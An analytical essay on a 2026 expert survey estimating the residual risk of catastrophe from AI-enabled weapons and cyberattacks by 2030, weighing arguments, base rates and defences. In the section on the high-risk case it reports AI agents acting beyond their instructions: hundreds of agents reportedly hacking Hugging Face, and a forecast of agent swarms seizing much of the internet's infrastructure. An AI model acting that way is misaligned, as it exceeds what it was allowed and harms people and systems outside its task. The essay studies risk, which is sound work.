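# Whether AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks remain catastrophic risks after pragmatic mitigations

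## What the expert survey asked and found

People can use AI to write malicious software, develop or improve weapons, and carry out attacks with them. Researchers disagree about how likely these uses are to cause a catastrophe by 2030, and about the residual risk, meaning the risk that would remain after governments and companies had done what they realistically can.

The disputed estimate comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026) by Saeri, Graham and colleagues, who surveyed 272 specialists in AI risk in late 2025. On average, the specialists who rated AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks saw a 21 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nobody adds new measures against AI risks, and a 12 percent chance if organisations and governments make pragmatic efforts. A catastrophic outcome means more than one million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars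 of loss, or comparable harm to infrastructure, rights or democracy. This was one of five risks, out of 24, for which the panel expected the chance of catastrophe to stay above ten percent after mitigation.

### Who answered, and how

A Delphi study surveys experts in several rounds, letting them see one another's anonymous answers and reasons and revise their own. A team from the University of Queensland and MIT's FutureTech research group ran this one in September, October and November 2025. In the first round, the experts gave ratings and optional reasons. Before each later round, they saw how the whole group had answered and read the comments. The forms came pre-filled with each person's earlier answers, so experts only had to edit the ones they wanted to change. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design,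 but the team says the bank had no influence on the data or the analysis.

The panelists came from 37 countries, but 79 percent were from Europe or North America. To qualify, they needed two years in a relevant job or three substantive contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The team invited 826 people by email or through a colleague's nomination, and 163 of them completed the survey. Others applied through a public form. The largest group, 102 people, worked at universities. Only 12 people worked in government and 9 at frontier AI companies. This matters for a question about weapons because much of the relevant knowledge is secret or commercial.

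The experts marked which of the 24 risks they knew about and judged severity only for those. For weapons and cyberattacks, 84 people claimed that knowledge. The 12 percent is therefore the average view of at most 84 people, and headlines about "272 experts" overstate how many people's views it reflects. The team recorded expertise only by risk category, so we don't know how many of the 84 came from computer security, biosecurity, or general AI policy.

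Each expert had 100 percentage points to spread over five levels of severity: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. The question, as MIT FutureTech reproduces it, was "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" from the named risk between 2025 and 2030. Putting 12 points on "catastrophic" meant giving catastrophic harm a 12 percent chance. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts were told to rate it by the worst one. The team then averaged the points across experts.

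The same answers also give a second measure, mean severity. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* calculates it by numbering the levels from 1 to 5, multiplying each number by the share of points that level received, and adding the results. An expert who spread the points 20, 30, 30, 15 and 5 from negligible to catastrophic would have a mean severity of 2.55. Mean severity reflects the whole range of expected harm and can change a lot while the catastrophic share barely moves.

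Every expert did this twice, once for each scenario. Under business as usual, organisations and governments continue their existing practices and add no new AI-specific mitigations. Under pragmatic mitigations, they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI". The scenario description was little more than that phrase. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept it short because they worried that a more exact version, such as a percentage of GDP, would anchor people on a number whose practical meaning even specialists could not judge. Six pilot testers took the phrase to mean realistic near-term measures, as intended.

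The authors acknowledge that, because the description was brief, different experts may have imagined different policies. One may have pictured new laws on who can buy synthetic DNA, while another pictured only somewhat better safeguards, meaning measures built into or around an AI model to stop harmful use, such as refusals, filters, monitoring or restricted access. Their answers would also have depended on what they expected of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and use outside the developer's control. The team also did not ask which mitigations would work. The 12 percent is therefore hard to check, because there is no list of measures for judging whether the second scenario has come about.

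### What the category covers

The category's full name is "Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm". It comes from the AI Risk Repository, a database in which Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) sorted published lists of AI risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The category covers using AI to develop cyber weapons, such as malware that is cheaper to write and more effective; to develop or improve other weapons, such as lethal autonomous weapons and CBRNE (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and high-yield explosive) weapons; or to "use weapons to cause mass harm".

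This category is very broad. It covers a criminal gang with better malware, a lone attacker trying to make a pathogen, and an army with autonomous drones. Saeri and colleagues list this breadth among the study's limitations. They didn't divide the category because the panel already had to rate 24 risks under two scenarios and give many further ratings, and a finer division would have asked too much of them. As a result, the published average doesn't show how much of the 12 percent is cyber risk and how much is biological or military. Two experts could both have answered 12 percent even if one dismissed engineered pandemics and the other dismissed catastrophic hacking.

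A neighbouring category, "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", also ended at 12 percent. The study places a harm under weapons and cyberattacks if it requires a human to wield AI as a weapon. The dangerous capabilities category covers what the systems can do, including deception, persuasion, cyber-offence, weapons design and copying themselves, whether the harm comes from misuse, an accident or a misaligned AI, one that acts against its users' or designers' goals. The two categories overlap in practice. The study's own example is an AI that helps someone make a bioweapon, which plausibly belongs in both. Adding the two figures would therefore count some of the same disasters twice. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the press release for the study, warns against combining any of the figures, because the categories overlap and the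 risks are not independent.

It is also unclear which harms count as coming "from" AI. In a comment on Slattery's *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), a forum post announcing the results, Vasco Grilo wondered whether the probabilities would have been much different had they covered all sources of risk. If not, AI might simply have become associated with existing dangers because it is now part of almost everything. The point has some force for cyberattacks, which caused large losses before AI had much to do with them. Settling it would require measuring uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with AI than with other resources such as the internet alone. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about uplift, so an expert could reasonably have counted every major attack in which AI played some part, or only attacks that would have failed without it.

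### The results

Under business as usual, the panel's mean probability of a catastrophic outcome from weapons and cyberattacks within five years was 21.0 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 15.1 to 27.5. The panel gave a higher probability only to dangerous capabilities. Under pragmatic mitigations the figure fell by nine points to about 12 percent, so the panel expected these mitigations to remove a little over two fifths of the catastrophic risk. If the danger were constant from year to year, the two probabilities would be equivalent to about 4.6 and 2.5 percent a year.

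Four of the risks that the panel rated most severe show how differently mitigation was expected to work:

| Risk | Catastrophic outcome, business as usual | Catastrophic outcome, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

Competitive dynamics, the pressure on developers and states to race one another, had the same mean severity as weapons and cyberattacks under business as usual (3.49 out of 5) but dropped well below ten percent. The other two risks that stayed above ten percent were environmental harm (12 percent) and inequality and unemployment (11 percent), and no risk fell below five percent.

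The direction of the change is better established than the level of severity. When Saeri and colleagues compared each expert's two answers, the fall in severity was statistically significant for all 24 risks. Some risks may have fallen further than others because experts think they are easier to reduce, because experts think mitigation has already begun, or simply because higher starting figures have more room to drop. The survey's design makes it impossible to tell these explanations apart.

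The average estimate of 21% is less reliable as an absolute figure. The interval of 15.1% to 27.5% comes from resampling the panel's answers, so it indicates how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not where the true chance of catastrophe probably lies. If all 84 experts answered, a rough calculation from the interval gives a standard deviation of nearly 30 percentage points. Since no answer can be below zero, such a wide spread around that average suggests that many experts gave low figures and a smaller number gave very high ones. This fits the remark in the paper that disagreement about severity was greatest in the tails, over how much probability to put on catastrophe.

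The 12 percent figure matters most here, but the paper and its supplement give no interval, median or measure of spread for it. The supplement shows intervals for severity only as a plot, and the underlying answers are in a public repository. If the uncertainty shrank in proportion to the average, the interval would run from roughly 9 to 16 percent, which includes 10 percent. That width is a guess, but an interval narrow enough to put the panel's average clearly above 10 percent would be surprising.

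The missing median may matter more. If seventy experts said 5 percent and fourteen said 47 percent, the mean would be exactly 12 percent, even though five in six had put the risk well below ten. The mean would be the same if nearly everyone said 12. Saeri and colleagues set a formal test of consensus for some of their other questions, such as who is responsible for each risk, but for severity they report only averages and distributions. The statement that experts judge the risk to be above ten percent therefore describes their average, and may not describe what most of the 84 believe.

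In a separate question, everyone on the panel could choose up to three of the 24 risks that they were most concerned would cause harm by 2030, whether or not they had claimed to know about them. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 percent of experts, ahead of power centralisation at 23.5 percent. If the choices had been spread evenly, at most 12.5 percent would have chosen each risk. This is evidence that specialists take the risk seriously, but the question covered harm of any size, so the answers do little to show whether 12 percent is the right number.

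### What the authors claim for the numbers

In a footnote to the results, Saeri and colleagues describe the probabilities as averages of subjective judgements that "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". They call ten percent a descriptive reference level for comparing 24 distributions, not an objective threshold, and add that small changes in the wording of the severity scale could move a risk across it. They also acknowledge that their panel consists of specialists who have no measured record as forecasters and may be more worried than most. Peter Slattery, one of the core researchers, was similarly modest in an interview with Burnham for *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, describing the risks as things experts think are "worth paying attention to now".

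The paper's discussion section makes the stronger claim that many frameworks for governing risk would treat a ten percent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, and it concludes that significantly more action is needed. This is hard to reconcile with treating ten percent as only a convenient line on a chart, because then being two points above it means little. Few regulators would accept a risk of 6 percent, or even 2, so the argument that the risk is intolerable would still hold at those levels and does not depend on whether the true figure is above ten percent.

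Press coverage left out most of the survey's caution. The Axios article *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* gave a one-in-five chance that AI would acquire dangerous abilities with weapons or do harm on a scale "that could kill millions". That figure assumes business as usual, and financial loss alone is enough to meet the definition behind it.

The experts gave their last ratings in November 2025, for a period ending in September 2030, so their estimates don't reflect anything AI systems, attackers or governments did in 2026.

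## The case that the risk stays above ten percent

The case that the risk stays above ten percent depends on two claims. The first is that the chance of a catastrophic outcome under business as usual is high, near the panel's 21 percent. The second is that pragmatic mitigations would remove less than about half of that risk, since a 52 percent cut would bring 21 percent down to ten. The panel's averages imply a 43 percent cut, so someone could accept the panel's business-as-usual estimate and still end up below ten percent by being slightly more hopeful about mitigation.

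The four arguments below concern how much mitigation can achieve. They don't establish how high the risk is under business as usual, so someone who puts that risk at 6 percent could accept all four and still estimate the remaining risk at less than ten percent.

### What the panel and others have said

Saeri and colleagues illustrate why the risk persists after mitigation by quoting one panelist, who expected cyberattacks by states and others to be "a permanent fixture".

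In a longer comment, one expert reckoned that cyberattacks involving AI already cost far more than $20 billion a year, a rate that reaches the survey's $100 billion threshold within five years. With pragmatic mitigations, the expert pictured a rough balance in which all sides have capable AI. Some attacks would still take forms that defenders had never seen, so "massive successful cyber attacks" would continue, but defenders would detect them and rebuild more often. The expert compared this to living in an earthquake zone, where people build better and treat the remaining losses as normal.

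This is the most direct support in the published comments for a high starting figure, but it depends on adding up years of ordinary losses, which many people would not call a catastrophe. The point about rebuilding could also support a lower figure, because a country that recovers quickly loses less, which could keep the damage from one attack below $100 billion. It is also hard to know how many panelists thought this way, because the team published three to five comments per risk, chosen partly for clarity and concreteness, and did not report how many experts agreed with each.

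Some former officials are at least as worried. For Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), seven former officials and security experts described what a major AI-enabled cyberattack would look like. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, was the most certain that an attack on an unprecedented scale is coming, calling it "assured," though he said it might take one year or five. Leon Panetta, a former defense secretary, feared that AI could strike backup systems as well as the original target, making quick recovery less likely. But Axios had asked them to imagine an attack, not to judge how likely one was, and an attack larger than any so far could still cost much less than $100 billion.

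The best-known warning about biological weapons came from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. His essay on the risks of much more capable AI, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), predicted that a "disturbed loner" would rise to "the capability level of the PhD virologist" (quoted in The Irish Times, 2026). The essay also expresses a deep belief that humanity can prevail. Neither Amodei nor the former officials gave a figure for the risk after mitigation in these statements, so the statements support the panel's concern but not its 12 percent estimate.

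Some of the most alarming predictions from 2026 are about AI agents attacking targets that nobody told them to attack. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of such agents could take over much of the internet's machinery and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which would pass the survey's threshold. About 700 OpenAI agents acted this way when they hacked the AI company Hugging Face (ABC News, *What are the top threats posed by AI*, 2026). But nobody in Amodei's scenario is using AI as a weapon, so it gives little reason to raise the estimate for weapons and cyberattacks.

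### Many routes to catastrophe

1. People can use AI to cause mass harm by several separate routes, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and other weapons.
2. Closing one route leaves the others open.
3. Pragmatic mitigations will close only some of them.

Therefore, a substantial risk will remain even if some mitigations work very well.

An example with invented figures shows how modest risks add up. Suppose the five-year risk of catastrophe is 7 percent from cyberattacks, 3 percent from biological weapons and 2.5 percent from other weapons. If these risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all three catastrophes is 0.93 × 0.97 × 0.975, or about 88 percent, which leaves about a 12 percent chance of at least one. Removing the biological risk entirely, which would be extremely difficult, would lower the total only to about 9.3 percent.

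That is still enough to bring the total below ten percent, but just halving the cyber risk would lower it more, to about 8.7 percent. With these figures, the total depends more on the largest risk than on the number of routes.

A critic would object that the routes are not separate. The same general-purpose model may help with both hacking and weapons design, and Saeri and colleagues point out that a safeguard on the model can therefore reduce several risks at once. The disasters may also tend to occur together, for example if AI advances quickly and governments lose control. Saeri and colleagues think that catastrophes from different AI risks are probably correlated. In the extreme case, where the biological and other weapons catastrophes happen only in futures that also have a cyber catastrophe, the combined risk in the example is 7 percent instead of 12.

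The premise is more convincing for harm that governments cause. One panelist thought that AI-enhanced drones had caused between 1,000 and 100,000 additional casualties in the war between Russia and Ukraine, and that pragmatic mitigations could not bring the harm from dangerous AI capabilities below 100 deaths. Making chatbots refuse to discuss pathogens doesn't limit an army's use of drones, and the government that would have to restrain the army often wants the drones. Even the top of the panelist's range is far below a million deaths, though, so the example shows that this kind of harm is hard to prevent but doesn't show that it will become catastrophic.

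### One gap may be enough

1. To prevent catastrophe, mitigations must cover nearly every capable model and every important target.
2. An attacker needs only one capable model without effective safeguards and one poorly defended target.
3. Some developers and some operators of critical systems will fall behind the rest.

Therefore, attackers will find a way through even if most companies and governments do their part.

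Panetta told Axios that once somebody has developed the technology, "you can't control who is going to have access to this". One panelist assumed fairly demanding mitigations, including mandatory testing before release and controls on computing power, and still expected "material residual risk" as models spread. Another pointed out that stealing a model costs much less than training one, so the incentive to steal grows with the cost of training. Nobody needs to steal an open-weight model, but how much this matters depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones.

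Small failure rates add up quickly when every developer has to succeed. If ten developers had comparable models, and each had an independent 95 percent chance of keeping its safeguards effective, the chance that all ten would succeed is only about 60 percent. (These figures are also invented.)

Some targets are also less protected than others. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, described a scenario in which a group without the best model loses control of its AI agents, and the agents attack critical infrastructure. He thought they would probably hit a less protected target, such as the water or food supply. In this scenario, a disaster could happen without the most advanced AI and without anyone planning it.

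The weak point is the premise that one model and one target are enough. They may be enough for an attack, but a catastrophe usually requires many further steps, and defenders can interrupt each of them. If an attacker had to get past three independent barriers that each stopped 70 percent of attempts, fewer than 3 percent would succeed. Saeri and colleagues similarly say that responsibility shared among many actors could provide defence in depth. Reaching a catastrophic scale is also difficult. Kevin Mandia, founder of the cybersecurity firm Mandiant, expected a major attack to hit a few specific targets or one industry, because attackers would not want to use up their best capabilities on everything at once. On the survey's scale, a blackout in several cities is severe, while the catastrophic level for infrastructure starts with damage across a continent.

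### Who pays for precaution

1. A developer that delays or restricts a model bears the cost, while most of the safety benefit goes to other people.
2. Companies in a race will avoid costs that their rivals don't share.
3. Governments could impose the same costs on every company, but they face lobbying and competition from other countries.

Therefore, the measures that companies and governments accept as pragmatic will stop short of what would be best for society.

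Saeri and colleagues make this argument, describing safety as a collective-action problem. They worry that developers and governments, the two groups their panel held most responsible, will both weaken when each should make up for the other's failures. One panelist expected firms to release models even when they knew serious harm was likely, as car and chemical companies have done with their products. Another noted that developers could gain trillions of dollars from very powerful AI but would not be held liable for the deaths if it wiped out humanity. Amodei, who runs one of the competing companies, wrote in September that a commercial "race to the bottom" can make misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism a more acute danger.

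I think the most important objection is about what the survey asked.

The pragmatic mitigations scenario assumes that companies and governments make cost-effective efforts, so doubts that they will are reasons to expect something closer to business as usual. Those doubts support the 12 percent figure only if "cost-effective" means cheap for the companies. If it means worthwhile for society, the scenario allows for a lot of spending, because lowering the chance of a $100 billion loss by even two percentage points is worth $2 billion.

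A critic could also dispute the premise that companies will avoid costs their rivals don't share. One panelist thought there were "very easy things" the industry could do to make the race less intense, such as forming a jointly owned insurance company through which developers would police one another, but was less sure about competition between countries. The panel expected pragmatic mitigations to cut the catastrophic risk from competitive dynamics to 7 percent, which suggests most members did not see racing as unstoppable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies also compete to look responsible, because job candidates and customers reward it. He also said that whether people can misuse a model for cyberattacks or biological weapons depends on its developer's safeguards, and that the right choices can make AI's risks "very small". His warnings are therefore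 poor evidence that the risk must stay above ten percent.

### Capability may outrun defences

1. AI gives attackers substantially better tools within months.
2. Laws, budgets and the replacement of old equipment take years.
3. Attackers can get the new tools before the defences are ready.

Therefore, defenders will spend much of the period to 2030 preparing for threats that attackers have already moved beyond.

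In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Congress can take several years to pass a law, while AI models went from struggling to write one sensible line of code to writing most of the leading developers' code within four years. He described cyber risks as already present, said biological risks might soon follow, and judged early policy responses to be at least a year behind. He also called earlier measures, such as transparency laws and export controls on chips, "not enough". A year's delay matters more when progress is fast. If attackers' capabilities doubled every year, defences a year behind would always face tools twice as powerful as the ones they were built for.

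One panelist extended this reasoning to 2030 using research by METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. If the trend continued, the expert wrote, AI agents would by then be able to overcome any present-day digital security challenge. Organisations with enough money to improve their defences at the same rate would stand some chance, but the average person would not. Michael Sulmeyer, a former assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy, told Axios that operators of hospitals and other critical services who treat security as a matter for the IT department will be slow to act, but that "it doesn't have to be that way".

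The easiest premise to dispute is that attackers get the new tools first. Developers can give defenders early access to a model, and the same AI that finds a weakness can help fix it. In his November essay, Amodei counts AI among the best tools for defending against malicious use. Jen Easterly, former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, doubted that AI would create a dramatic new class of attack and expected it to amplify familiar tactics against insecure software and brittle systems. If she is right, defenders already know much of what they need to do, and the risk in 2030 will depend heavily on how quickly they do it.

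## The case that mitigations bring the risk below ten percent

The residual risk can fall below ten percent even if mitigations are not unusually effective. With the panel's 43 percent cut, it would be 9.7 percent if the risk under business as usual were 17 percent instead of 21. The 17 percent figure lies within the panel's interval.

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known statement of the outlook behind lower estimates. They expect society to manage AI much as it managed earlier general-purpose technologies, mostly with existing regulation and defences. Some biosecurity researchers doubt that a lack of AI is what stops people from making biological weapons, and some security specialists expect AI to eventually help defenders more than attackers.

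None of these writers offers a figure such as 6 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor refuse to on principle, because they see no set of similar past events or precise model from which anyone could calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe. Their objection applies equally to estimates above and below ten percent. Superforecasters, generalists with a measured record of accurate predictions, do give figures. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that domain experts often give much higher figures than superforecasters for extreme outcomes.

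A risk below ten percent can still be serious. A six percent risk over five years is about one chance in seventeen. Narayanan and Kapoor write that the risk of bioweapons "is real". Their follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), says that poorly defended schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk from AI-enabled cyberattacks.

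### What has happened so far

The first argument for a low figure is the base rate, or how often such events have happened. *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) collects public estimates for 24 cyber events between 1998 and 2024 that each hit many victims and cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars. None reached $100 billion. The two most costly were the malicious programs SoBig, in 2003, and MyDoom, in 2004, at about $73 billion each. Terrorists and other non-state attackers have come nowhere near killing a million people.

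| Event or record | Loss or deaths | Survey threshold | Threshold divided by record |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoBig, 2003, the costliest cyber event | $73 billion | $100 billion | 1.4 |
| NotPetya, 2017, the costliest since 2009 | $13 billion | $100 billion | 7.7 |
| Attacks of 11 September 2001, the deadliest by terrorists | 2,977 victims | 1 million | 336 |
| All chemical terrorism, 1970–2021 | 44 deaths | 1 million | about 23,000 |

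The last row comes from *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021*, which counted 353 incidents. Its death total looks low because it includes only seven deaths from the 1995 Tokyo subway attack, which is usually said to have killed a dozen or more people. Correcting this would barely change the comparison. Attacks on the nuclear industry have also killed few people. *50 Years of Terrorism against the Nuclear Industry* found 91 attacks between 1970 and 2020, with 19 deaths.

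The cyber figures are much less reliable. Many come from popular lists of the worst computer viruses, and the only source for several events is a single firm, which critics accused of spreading fear. Published estimates for NotPetya run from $3 billion to $57 billion. Johansmeyer thinks the figures are more likely to be too high than too low, because publishers and security companies gain from alarming numbers. If so, the true record lies further below the threshold. But the events of 2003 together cost more than $130 billion, so the world has already passed the survey's threshold if losses are added up by year.

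The absence of a past catastrophe is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, gives 1/(*n* + 2) for the next year after *n* years without it. After 27 years without a $100 billion cyber event, the chance is 3.4 percent for the next year and about 15 percent for the next five. The panel's 43 percent cut would lower the five-year figure to just under 9 percent, not counting any risk from other weapons.

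The case for a risk well below ten percent also depends on the trend. Every event from 2009 to 2024 cost less than the average for the whole set, $14.8 billion. The 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost the British economy about £1.9 billion, according to *The global cyber landscape in 2025*, a review by Estonia's cybersecurity authority, RIA. It was the most expensive cyberattack in British history, but its cost was only a few percent of the survey's threshold.

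Past rates are a poor guide to future risk if AI changes the number of capable attackers. Suppose the historical risk of a catastrophe was 1 percent a year, or about 5 percent over five years. If AI tripled the number of capable attackers and the risk rose in proportion, the five-year risk would be about 14 percent.

About 82 percent of the losses in Johansmeyer's data came from 1998 to 2004, when mass use of the internet was new. Johansmeyer takes the later decline as a sign that security matured. But Narayanan and Kapoor recall that early internet worms briefly upset the balance between attackers and defenders, when 15-year-olds could bring down major websites, and they accept that AI might upset it again. If it does, losses in the years before 2030 may look more like those of 2003 than those of 2015.

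The record of terrorism also leaves out governments. Several wars of the past century killed more than a million people, and the survey's category includes weapons that armies use. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis, so their case for optimism doesn't cover that part of the risk.

### A long chain of steps

A catastrophic attack has many steps, and all of them must succeed. If there are five steps and each has a 60 percent chance of success, the whole attack has about an 8 percent chance (0.6⁵).

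Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, apply this reasoning to biological weapons. They describe a chain that runs from malicious intent to the release of a working weapon, and point out that chatbots supply information, which is typically needed early in it. In the example above, an AI that made one step certain would raise the chance of success from 8 to 13 percent and leave the other four steps as hard as before.

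Their review covers models from 2024 and earlier, so it is a poor guide to what AI can do now. Its point about physical work has held up better. In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina writes that AI speeds up the search for knowledge but people will still have to do the laboratory work for the foreseeable future. Jetelina leaves open how much of the barrier is knowledge and how much is skill, equipment and time. A later section covers the laboratory trials that try to measure this.

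The 8 percent is the chance that one attempt succeeds. Two independent attempts would have a 15 percent chance of at least one success. To keep the risk below ten percent over multiple attempts, each step's chance of success must therefore be well below 60 percent. If it were 35 percent for each of the five steps, an attempt would have about a 0.5 percent chance of success. Even then, the chance of at least one success in twenty independent attempts would be 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5 percent.

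Multiplying the probabilities of the steps also assumes that success at one step is unrelated to success at the next. In practice, a skilled and well-funded group is likely to do well at all of them. Suppose half of all attackers have a 90 percent chance at every step and the other half have a 30 percent chance. The average chance at each step is still 60 percent, but a randomly chosen attacker has about a 30 percent chance of completing all five steps, instead of the 8 percent found by multiplying the averages.

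Dependence between attempts, by contrast, can lower the total risk. If the same obstacle would stop all twenty attackers, the later attempts add little, and the total could stay close to the 0.5 percent risk of a single attempt.

AI could also help attackers a little at every step. Raising the chance of success at all five steps from 60 to 70 percent would raise the overall chance to 17 percent, more than making one step certain would. This matters most for cyberattacks, because software can carry out many of the steps and try again with little effort after a failure, while an attacker who needs a laboratory has fewer chances.

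### Defending where attackers have to pass

Defenders can also choose which step in the chain to disrupt. Halving the chance of success at one unavoidable step halves the chance that the whole attack succeeds. That alone would nearly bring the panel's business-as-usual figure down to ten percent.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the best places to defend against misuse are downstream of the model, where an attacker tries to use what the AI has produced. Whether a request is harmful often depends on information the model doesn't have. The same persuasive email could advertise a product or trick an employee into giving away a password. Safeguards strict enough to stop every misuse would block a lot of honest work, while looser ones would miss attackers who split a harmful project into innocent-looking tasks. They still see some use for safeguards on models, mainly against casual misuse, but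 they would put the main defences in email filters, browsers and operating systems. For biological weapons, the main defences would be controls on materials and synthesis screening, in which DNA suppliers check what is ordered and by whom.

Someone who downloads an open-weight model and removes its safeguards still has to obtain materials and equipment and learn to use them, so one gap in the defenses may not be enough for an attack. Controls at those points work whether the attacker got help from AI, a textbook or a colleague. They also limit the damage if a developer's safeguards fail or a thief steals a model.

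Downstream defences need many organisations to act, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the US government's record on them underwhelming. They blame a slow political process that makes it easier to restrict a few AI companies than to improve security across society. This, like the doubts about companies' incentives, counts against the lower estimate only if the defences would arrive too late even when governments try.

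Cyberattackers usually need an unfixed software flaw, and AI is making flaws much easier to find. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) reports that developers of its Firefox browser fixed 271 vulnerabilities found by an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. Mozilla reasons that the number of flaws is finite, so making them easier to find favours defenders, who can remove them for good. It warns that this could stop being true if AI-written code becomes too complex for people to understand.

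Some evidence comes from beyond one browser. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, studied large US technology firms to which Anthropic gave early access to the same model. These firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to Chinese and Russian firms without access, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. But they are among the organisations best able to use such a tool, and a hospital with old equipment may gain much less.

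Other evidence suggests at least that attackers have no automatic advantage. In *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), researchers ran contests in which AI agents attacked one another's systems while defending their own. When a defence counted as successful only if it also kept services running, the difference between attack and defence success rates was not statistically significant. However, both sides had the same kind of AI and faced the same rules, which real defenders can't count on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* left open whether attackers or defenders benefit more, and found that AI had so far mostly made existing kinds of attack faster or larger.

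Timing is the main weakness in the hopeful view of software. The security specialist Bruce Schneier agreed with Mozilla in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), provided developers can fix flaws and get the fixes to users quickly. In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (2026), he expected defenders to have the advantage eventually but the near future to be more dangerous, because many systems never receive fixes and some can't. The forum post *Vulnerabilities and exploits* also forecasts that defence will win after a difficult 2026 and 2027. Both years fall inside the survey's five-year period, so someone could accept these long-run forecasts and still put the risk by 2030 above ten percent.

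### Few people both can and want to

Twenty attempts, each with a 0.5 percent chance of success, would bring the risk close to ten percent, so it matters how many people would try. The last argument is that very few actors have both the means and the wish to kill on a catastrophic scale. Governments have the means but usually have strong reasons to hold back, including the threat of retaliation. Most criminals want money and need victims who can still pay. The few people who do want mass death mostly lack the training, equipment and patience to cause it.

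Peppin and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 30,000 people in the world have the skills and access to materials needed for a biological attack. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a million is willing to carry one out. Then the expected number of willing people among the 30,000 is 0.03, so there are probably none.

This protection could disappear if AI made many more people capable. By the same arithmetic, if three million people were capable, the expected number of willing ones would be three, even if nobody had become more malicious. The example also assumes that skill and malice are unrelated. Years of training may keep out many unstable or violent people, and Amodei fears that AI would remove this filter by giving a loner a virologist's abilities.

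There is little evidence about intent. The chemical terrorism study found that incidents fell from 32 in 2016 to three to five a year in 2020 and 2021, which fits the idea that few people try. But a count of attacks can't separate people who didn't want to attack from those who wanted to and couldn't, and AI would help only the second group. Some people are trying. Jetelina reports that Anthropic published five cases of people using its model to work on biological weapons and banned the accounts involved.

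The scarcity of people who want to cause a catastrophe also offers less protection when the catastrophe is financial, because an attack can do far more damage than its makers planned. Johansmeyer's *Surprising stats* recounts how Russian military intelligence created NotPetya, which spread quickly from its intended target in Ukraine to major companies around the world. An attacker who wanted only to hurt one country, or to collect a ransom, could cause $100 billion of damage by mistake, though killing a million people by mistake is much harder.

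## How the definition of catastrophe changes the answer

Some of the disagreement about the 12 percent comes from people predicting different things. One person may expect ordinary cybercrime losses to total more than $100 billion, while another expects no attack to kill a million people. They could give very different probabilities even if they agree on the facts.

### The severity scale

The scale that Saeri and colleagues gave the panel had five levels and covered ten kinds of harm, from physical injury to loss of privacy. These are the top three levels for the kinds of harm that matter most here:

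| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Several towns lose services |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Several cities lose power |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more | Several countries lose power |

Harms at the same level are not equally bad. Placing a million deaths at the same level as $100 billion values each death at $100,000. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) pairs $100 billion with only 50 deaths in one of its questions. The infrastructure example, "multiple countries without power", gives no duration, so an evening-long blackout in two small countries would qualify. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not match across kinds of harm, and say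 this is almost unavoidable in a scale covering 24 risks.

The wording for financial loss also conflicts with the number. The catastrophic level reads "Economic collapse to global economic collapse", but $100 billion is only about 0.1 percent of what the world produces in a year. Experts who relied on the wording were therefore judging a much rarer event than those who relied on the number. Later summaries keep only the numbers. For example, *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study of which AI risks large companies acknowledge, gives a million deaths or $100 billion as examples of a catastrophic outcome.

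No severity level covers losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. One panelist, rating the risk of inequality and unemployment, asked which level to choose for such losses. The NotPetya, SoBig and MyDoom cyberattacks all fall in this range, so an expert who expected another attack of that size had to round down to severe or up to catastrophic.

The gap between the severe and catastrophic levels dates from the survey's pilot. The draft scale started the catastrophic level at $10 billion, but pilot testers, who talked through their reasoning as they filled in the survey, found this too low. Saeri and colleagues raised the threshold to $100 billion, also because some risks already caused more than $10 billion of damage a year and research on global catastrophes tends to use a threshold of $100 billion or higher. They left the severe level ending at $10 billion and decided against adding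 a sixth level because they thought it would make the survey harder without making it much more precise.

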